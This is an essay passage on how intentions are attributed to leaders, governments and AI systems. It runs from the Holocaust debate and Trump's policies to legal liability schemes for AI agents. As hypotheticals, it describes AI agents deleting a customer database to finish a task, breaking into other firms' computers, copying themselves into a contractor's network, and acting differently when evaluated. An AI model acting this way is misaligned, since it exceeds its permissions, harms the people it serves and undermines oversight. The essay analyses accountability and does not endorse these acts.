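Hitler's dealings with Stalin are better explained by a fixed aim pursued opportunistically than by a fixed aim or opportunism alone. Their pact of August 1939 seemed to contradict what Hitler had said about communism, but it left him free to attack Poland and then France. The Soviet Union was supplying Germany with grain and oil when he invaded it in June 1941. An opportunist with no fixed aim would have had little reason to attack such a useful supplier, but a leader who wanted its land would have had a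 strong one.

The case that Hitler intended to conquer the east depends on evidence other than the attempt itself. He wrote about such a conquest some fifteen years earlier, specifically enough that his later actions could have shown he didn't mean it. Trump's 1987 advertisement is the same kind of evidence about his aims on payments by allies. Nobody has produced anything comparable about Greenland.

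### The path to the Holocaust

Historians have had a harder version of this argument about the murder of Europe's Jews. In a 1981 essay, Tim Mason called the two sides "intentionalists" and "functionalists". Intentionalists such as Lucy Dawidowicz held that Hitler had wanted to exterminate the Jews since the end of the First World War and that his later policies were steps towards that. Functionalists such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen thought there had been no such plan. In their account, Nazi agencies competed for influence, created problems for themselves, and turned to ever more extreme solutions.

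Each side could cite evidence that the other had trouble explaining. In January 1939, Hitler publicly threatened that a world war would lead to the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. But throughout the 1930s his government had pressed Jews to emigrate, and in 1940 German officials spent months planning to deport them to Madagascar. These policies are hard to explain if the regime had already decided to kill them all.

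The killing also expanded in stages. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, German squads at first shot mainly Jewish men, but within about two months many squads were killing women and children too. That December the Germans began using gas at Chelmno, in occupied Poland. Senior officials met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate a programme of murder already under way.

Most historians now combine parts of both accounts. Christopher Browning thinks that Hitler was central to the crucial decisions, which Browning believes were made in stages in 1941 and did not follow a plan made decades before. Ian Kershaw explains that so much could happen without detailed orders because officials guessed what Hitler would want and competed to provide it. Kershaw quotes a Nazi official who said in 1934 that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer". Hitler's hatred of Jews and his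 wish to be rid of them were constant, and over time he and his subordinates adopted mass murder as the means.

Improvisation doesn't lessen guilt, though some intentionalists accused functionalists of making Nazism seem trivial, as though a genocide with no master plan were a sort of accident. A commander who started shooting children in August 1941 without waiting for a written order was improvising, and he intended to kill them. Likewise, if Hitler decided on extermination in 1941 and not in 1918, he still fully intended it when he carried it out, even though he had held the intention for less time.

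Historians of the Holocaust therefore had to ask separately whether someone had a long-term plan and whether they meant to do what they did at each step. People who see leaders as black boxes tend to treat these as one question.

### Governments that look more organised than they are

Foreign officials usually have to judge whether a leader has a plan before the archives are opened. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that governments commonly see the conduct of other governments as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials experience the muddles and rivalries in their own government, but they see mainly the results of another government's work and are tempted to attribute them to a single plan.

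On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Some of President Kennedy's advisers took this for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot had lost his way, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation.

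Jervis's conclusion is a reason to be less confident that a rival has a hidden strategy, especially when the only evidence is that several actions seem to fit together. It doesn't show that the rival has no plan. Because he drew it from historical cases, it also doesn't establish how often governments overestimate a rival's planning, or by how much.

An action can have a large effect that the person nominally in charge may not have chosen. In July 1941, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, apparently expecting that Japan could still buy some oil. The officials who handled applications for the money didn't release it, so the freeze became a complete oil embargo. In a 1975 article, the historian Irvine Anderson called this "a bureaucratic reflex" and argued that Roosevelt learned of it only weeks later, when backing down would have looked weak. Other historians think he knew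 more. Either way, many of Japan's leaders saw the embargo as settled American policy.

A group can even choose something that no member wants. Suppose three ministers vote separately on whether to impose sanctions, open talks and withdraw troops. Each of them wants a different pair of these measures and thinks that doing all three would be a mistake:

| | Sanctions | Talks | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
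| First minister | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second minister | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third minister | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The government does all three. A foreign observer might work out an ingenious strategy behind the combination, but nobody in the cabinet had one.

It is hard to infer Trump's intentions from what the United States does, because other officials also shape its policy. The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to 'own' Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026) reports that diplomats spent months on the wording of the Greenland agreement and waited for the right moment to show it to Trump. They and Trump may have meant quite different things by it. Simms doubts how far the 2017 National Security Strategy, an official statement of the government's aims, reflected Trump's own views. In *Fractured* (2019), Hendrickson saw endless improvisation in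 the style of Trump's first two years but more continuity in substance than most people recognised. Some of that continuity may have come from the rest of the government.

We can partly separate a president's aims from his officials' by seeing which policies persist when the officials change. Trump replaced nearly all his senior advisers between his two terms but imposed tariffs in both, so the tariffs probably reflect what he wants. His support for Ukraine was less steady. He armed it in his first term but briefly suspended intelligence help in 2025, which suggests that his earlier advisers had more influence on that policy. Lindberg and Teague apply the same reasoning to the use of force. Trump was at least as willing to use force after his first-term officials had gone, which is evidence against attributing that term's aggressive policies to officials who secretly opposed him.

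It can still make sense to say that a government intends something, even if no one person has the whole intention in mind. A cabinet can adopt a plan, have its departments work out the means and reject proposals that conflict with the plan, much as a person does in Bratman's account. So far, the three ministers have only passed three motions. If they notice next week that the sanctions are ruining the talks, and agree to drop one for the sake of the other, they will have begun to act on a common plan. If each department instead carries on with its own measure, the government will have three policies and no plan that unites them.

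## What attributing intentions changes for responsibility

How we describe a leader or an AI system affects whether it makes sense to demand an explanation or only to prevent harm. A cabinet whose three policies don't fit together still has to defend them in parliament, and a minister can't avoid questions about the sanctions by saying that nobody planned the combination. But nobody demands an explanation from a flood, and a parent can move a vase out of a toddler's reach without holding the toddler to account.

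### Arguing with people and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) described two attitudes we can take to someone. If a colleague treads on your hand and you resent it, you are treating her as a person who owed you more care and who could explain herself or apologise. This is the participant attitude, which also includes gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If you take the objective attitude, you treat her as something to manage, cure or train. Strawson thought you could fight or even negotiate with someone you saw wholly this way, but "you cannot reason with him".

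Some excuses leave the participant attitude in place. If your colleague didn't see your hand, she still owes you care, but she didn't fail to give it. Other excuses are about the person. The Open University's teaching material on Strawson distinguishes people who are temporarily not fully responsible from people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. Strawson thought the objective attitude was appropriate toward the second group.

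People we don't hold fully responsible may still have intentions. A four-year-old who throws a shoe at his sister probably means to hit her. Showing that something caused a person's behaviour isn't enough to excuse them either. Some philosophers thought we should give up resentment if earlier events determine everything we do. Strawson replied that determinism wouldn't make everyone a child or deranged. Similarly, even if years of applause shaped a politician's behaviour, that doesn't show that nobody can reason with him.

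In the extracts that Bownds reprints, Burton calls counterarguments irrelevant and ends by asking how anyone could change a machine "devoid of the common features that bind humanity". He is already taking the objective attitude, because he asks how to alter Trump, not how to persuade him or hold him to his word. REINS would add "responsibility" to the missing features, and remarks that without Trump's name the sentence could open a research proposal for its own project on AI. The question is sensible when asked about software, but by asking it about a president, Burton assumes that reasoning with the president is hopeless.

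Strawson accepted that we sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or to escape the strain of involvement. An aide who schedules difficult briefings for the morning, when the president is calmer, is managing him, but she can still blame him for what he does in the afternoon. Something is lost when people never return to the participant attitude. *Reactivity and Refuge* argues that people who treat a competent spouse this way stop seeing the spouse as able to determine the meaning of their own behaviour. Voters have a more distant relationship with their president, but if they regard his promises as a machine's output, he can't betray them by breaking one.

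### Does the black-box view excuse the powerful?

An obvious objection to the black-box view is that it excuses leaders. If Trump has no reasons for his decisions, he has none to defend, and the blame moves to whoever supplied his data. O'Neil's column describes Trump's early executive orders as promptings from Steve Bannon, then his chief strategist, with help from Fox News. She clearly meant this as a warning, since she calls the network running the government "ethics-free", but warning people about Trump as a machine is different from accusing him of wrongdoing.

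A defender can reply that the description may be correct, and that wanting somebody to blame is no reason to reject it. It might also be useful. O'Neil says that Trump doesn't mind being hated but hates being ignored. If so, an indignant speech may reward him, and his critics would do better to manage the attention he gets.

The reply is right that a description can be true and inconvenient, but this one would excuse Trump only if it showed that he is unable to respond to reasons, and not just unwilling. Trump gave Trey Yingst practical reasons for not taking Kharg Island. Those may not have been his real reasons, but he can see that they matter, so voters can fairly ask him to justify his decision. O'Neil also says that Trump's training data lacks informed legal advice and an understanding of the Constitution. A president can get legal advice by asking for it, so Trump can also be blamed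 for his ignorance.

Even if Trump never listened to anyone, counterarguments would still matter. A senator who argues with him in public may persuade voters, judges or the officials who have to carry out his orders.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call attributing a machine's properties to something that isn't a machine "mechanomorphism". They argue that people who get used to treating machines as human may start to treat humans as machines. Comparing a politician to a chatbot carries this risk, because people don't generally expect a chatbot to feel shame.

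### Having a goal, answering for it and paying

Suppose a shop's AI agent deletes the customer database to finish installing a payment system by morning. We can ask whether the agent had a goal, whether it can answer for what it did, and who should pay for the damage. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A toddler who throws a cup to get attention has a goal but can't answer for what he did. A delivery driver who carelessly causes a crash can answer for it, but his employer usually has to pay.

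We could test for the agent's goal by checking whether it would have left the database alone if the installation hadn't required deleting it. To answer for the deletion, the agent would also have to give its real reason, recognise what was wrong with it, and act differently because of that. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, without presupposing that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

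Current agents can do part of what answering for an action requires. If the owner explains that refunds depended on the old records, the agent may restore them and start keeping backups, so counterarguments affect it. But an agent that would redesign a logo because of a stray sentence in a file might give way to a bad argument just as easily. The owner could test this by making a good objection and a bad one in the same firm tone. If only the good one changes what the agent does, that is some evidence that she is reasoning with it and not just operating it. Even then, an apology means little if the agent retains nothing from the conversation when it starts its next job.

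### Judging by conduct

Courts often assign responsibility without settling what anyone privately intended. In 1952, after some drinking, a Virginia farm owner named Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, use this case to argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility rather than to describe inner states. They add that courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and that American statutes recognise contracts made by unsupervised software.

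This is convincing for contracts, because the other party has to rely on what he can see, but less convincing for crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took old bomb casings from an air force range, believing the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't been free to decide whether he meant to steal. Gervais and Nay note that juries ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances. But a jury can infer it wrongly, which suggests that its verdict is about something beyond the evidence. List's point about driving licences applies here too, since evidence of an intention isn't the intention itself.

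Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, claim that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. If a law requires proof of intention, people might escape liability by letting a program do the harm. They propose that courts either presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or set intention aside and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable care. They argue that nobody should be held to a lower standard because they replaced a person with a program. A firm that uses software to look after clients' savings, for instance, would owe them the same loyalty and care as a human adviser would.

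Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a list of a senator's crimes and it invents several. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot did either. They compare the chatbot to a defective product and ask whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested for the problem, filtered the output and warned users. If the user publishes the list, the ordinary defamation rules apply to the user, who has intentions and should know that chatbots make things up.

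Courts ask what a human speaker knew or intended in order to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet about lawful things for fear of a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence.

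Fear of lawsuits can still make an AI system's developer too cautious. A company might make its chatbot refuse every question about politicians' criminal records, including questions it would have answered correctly. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious liar just because people want to hear him. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because users would also lose true answers. But under their standard of reasonable care, a company wouldn't be liable for every falsehood, so the number of true answers lost would depend on how much care courts demanded.

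Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI systems have intentions. But both pairs want to hold people responsible, largely through the same legal routes, so a judge could follow either without deciding whether Dennett or Block is right about minds. An AI system's goals still matter as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. If tests have shown a company that its agent breaks into other firms' computers when its task is blocked, the company should expect this to happen again, whether or not the behaviour counts as intentional.

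### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off price data. B2C2's program fell back on a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software, which was closing the positions of customers whose collateral looked too low, bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

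Quoine argued that the contracts weren't binding, because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority of the judges asked what the programmer, one of B2C2's directors, had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades were made. They found that he hadn't known anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and hadn't deliberately ignored the possibility. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

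The majority's approach suited a program that did only what its programmer had told it to do. The trial judge had left open how courts should treat an AI system that could be said to have a mind of its own. Suppose a trained agent discovers that exchanges misprice things when their data fails, and learns to wait for such failures. Its developers may not know this, so a court could learn little from what they knew about whether the agent was exploiting a mistake. The court could still use Mance's question and Ayres and Balkin's question about reasonable care.

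### When courts may not ask about motives

Courts may also disregard motives that nobody doubts exist. *Trump v. United States* (2024) concerned charges that Trump had conspired to overturn the result of the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. It also held that judges may not inquire into a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. If a president dismisses an ambassador out of spite, for example, a judge can't use the spite as a reason to classify the dismissal as unofficial.

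The ruling rests on the nature of the office. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that if courts could examine a president's motives, anyone could bring an obviously official act before them by alleging an improper purpose, and that fear of prosecution would make presidents hesitate to act. He didn't suggest that presidents lack motives, and the rule would be pointless if they did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the rule would protect even corrupt uses of official power. For unofficial acts, prosecutors still have to prove whatever intent the crime requires. Voters, and members of Congress weighing impeachment, can consider a president's motives for either kind of act.

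In *Counterman*, the Court also worried that fear would deter people from acting lawfully, but there it required prosecutors to prove what the defendant understood. So the same worry can be a reason to examine someone's state of mind or to refuse to. Someone who accepted Burton's view would also stop asking why the president dismissed the ambassador, but only because they thought there was nothing to find out.

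### Fining an AI agent

*Law-Following AI* observes that modern law always directs its commands at human beings, and that even laws to protect animals work by imposing duties on people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think this won't be enough for AI agents, which already make decisions that no human reviews. They imagine a legal system in which courts can punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee murders people. That law would give the employee, the person best placed to prevent the murders, no reason to prevent them.

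To penalise an AI agent, a court would first have to identify which agent was responsible. In one example, a householder lets an AI system improve her internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist. Penalising one of the others will deter the culprit only if the culprit cares what happens to that agent, just as punishing a woman for her twin's crimes deters the twin only if the twin cares about her.

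Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, sign its actions with a digital certificate, and pay damages if it lost a lawsuit. Agents that need its resources for their own goals would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm. Gervais and Nay report that several American states already allow AI systems to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, so the A-corp would be a smaller change than it sounds.

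Arbel and colleagues say that an AI system "wants" something "in a purely behaviorist sense", meaning that it has a goal, not that it would feel anything if it failed. That may be enough for deterrence, depending on how the system responds to penalties. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns an A-corp £1,000 each time but carries a one-in-ten risk of £20,000 in damages, for an average loss of £1,000. A planner that knows about the damages will avoid the shortcut. A trial-and-error learner without a model will keep taking it until it incurs a penalty, on average on the tenth attempt, and by then it has harmed people. Both may "want" money in the behavioural sense, but the threat of a penalty deters only the planner.

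An agent whose goals keep changing would also be hard to deter. Arbel and colleagues answer that badly organised A-corps will waste their resources and fail, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. This resembles Alchian's argument about firms, and it may be true of the survivors. But the people harmed by an A-corp that goes bankrupt may receive very little compensation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two models of accountability for AI agents. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other makes the agent a legal person with assets to pay judgments. The A-corp, which humans own and an AI system manages, borrows from both. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood is necessary or sufficient. She points out that for two thousand years,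 nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Without a human manager, an A-corp might be able to pay for the harm it does but have no one who can explain the decision.

### Scoring a system before it causes harm

Lawsuits come after the damage. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent, and supervising it accordingly. Evaluators would give it between 0 and 4 points for each of five things:

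- **Purpose:** whether it keeps to a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** whether it anticipates consequences.
- **Volition:** whether it starts things without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** whether it persists through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** whether its means fit its ends.

The average determines its level:

| Average score | Intentionality level |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 1 |
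| 2 to just under 3 | 2 |
| 3 to just under 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 4 |

Several of these criteria come from Bratman's account of plans, but Chiappetta and Mahari use them only to describe behaviour and make no claim about consciousness. In their example, a lawyer uses a program that drafts contracts, revises clauses unprompted and suggests negotiating positions. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. The safeguards might include having the lawyer approve important clauses and limiting the changes the program can make by itself. Developers could also lower a system's score by giving it less memory or fewer tools.

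The average can be misleading, though. A system that scores 4 for purpose and 3 for everything else has an average of 3.2 and is at level 3. If its foresight falls to 0, its average falls to 2.6, which puts it at level 2, so it might be supervised less closely. Yet it still pursues the same goal just as persistently, now without anticipating the damage. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend restricting systems that are persistent and act unprompted but have little foresight. Supervisors would therefore need to look at all five scores, not just the level.

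Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test, that the thresholds are provisional, and that a system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. Even a reliable score wouldn't settle who should pay if the program added a ruinous clause and a tired lawyer approved it. A court would want to know whether she had read the clause and whether her firm had given her enough time to read it.
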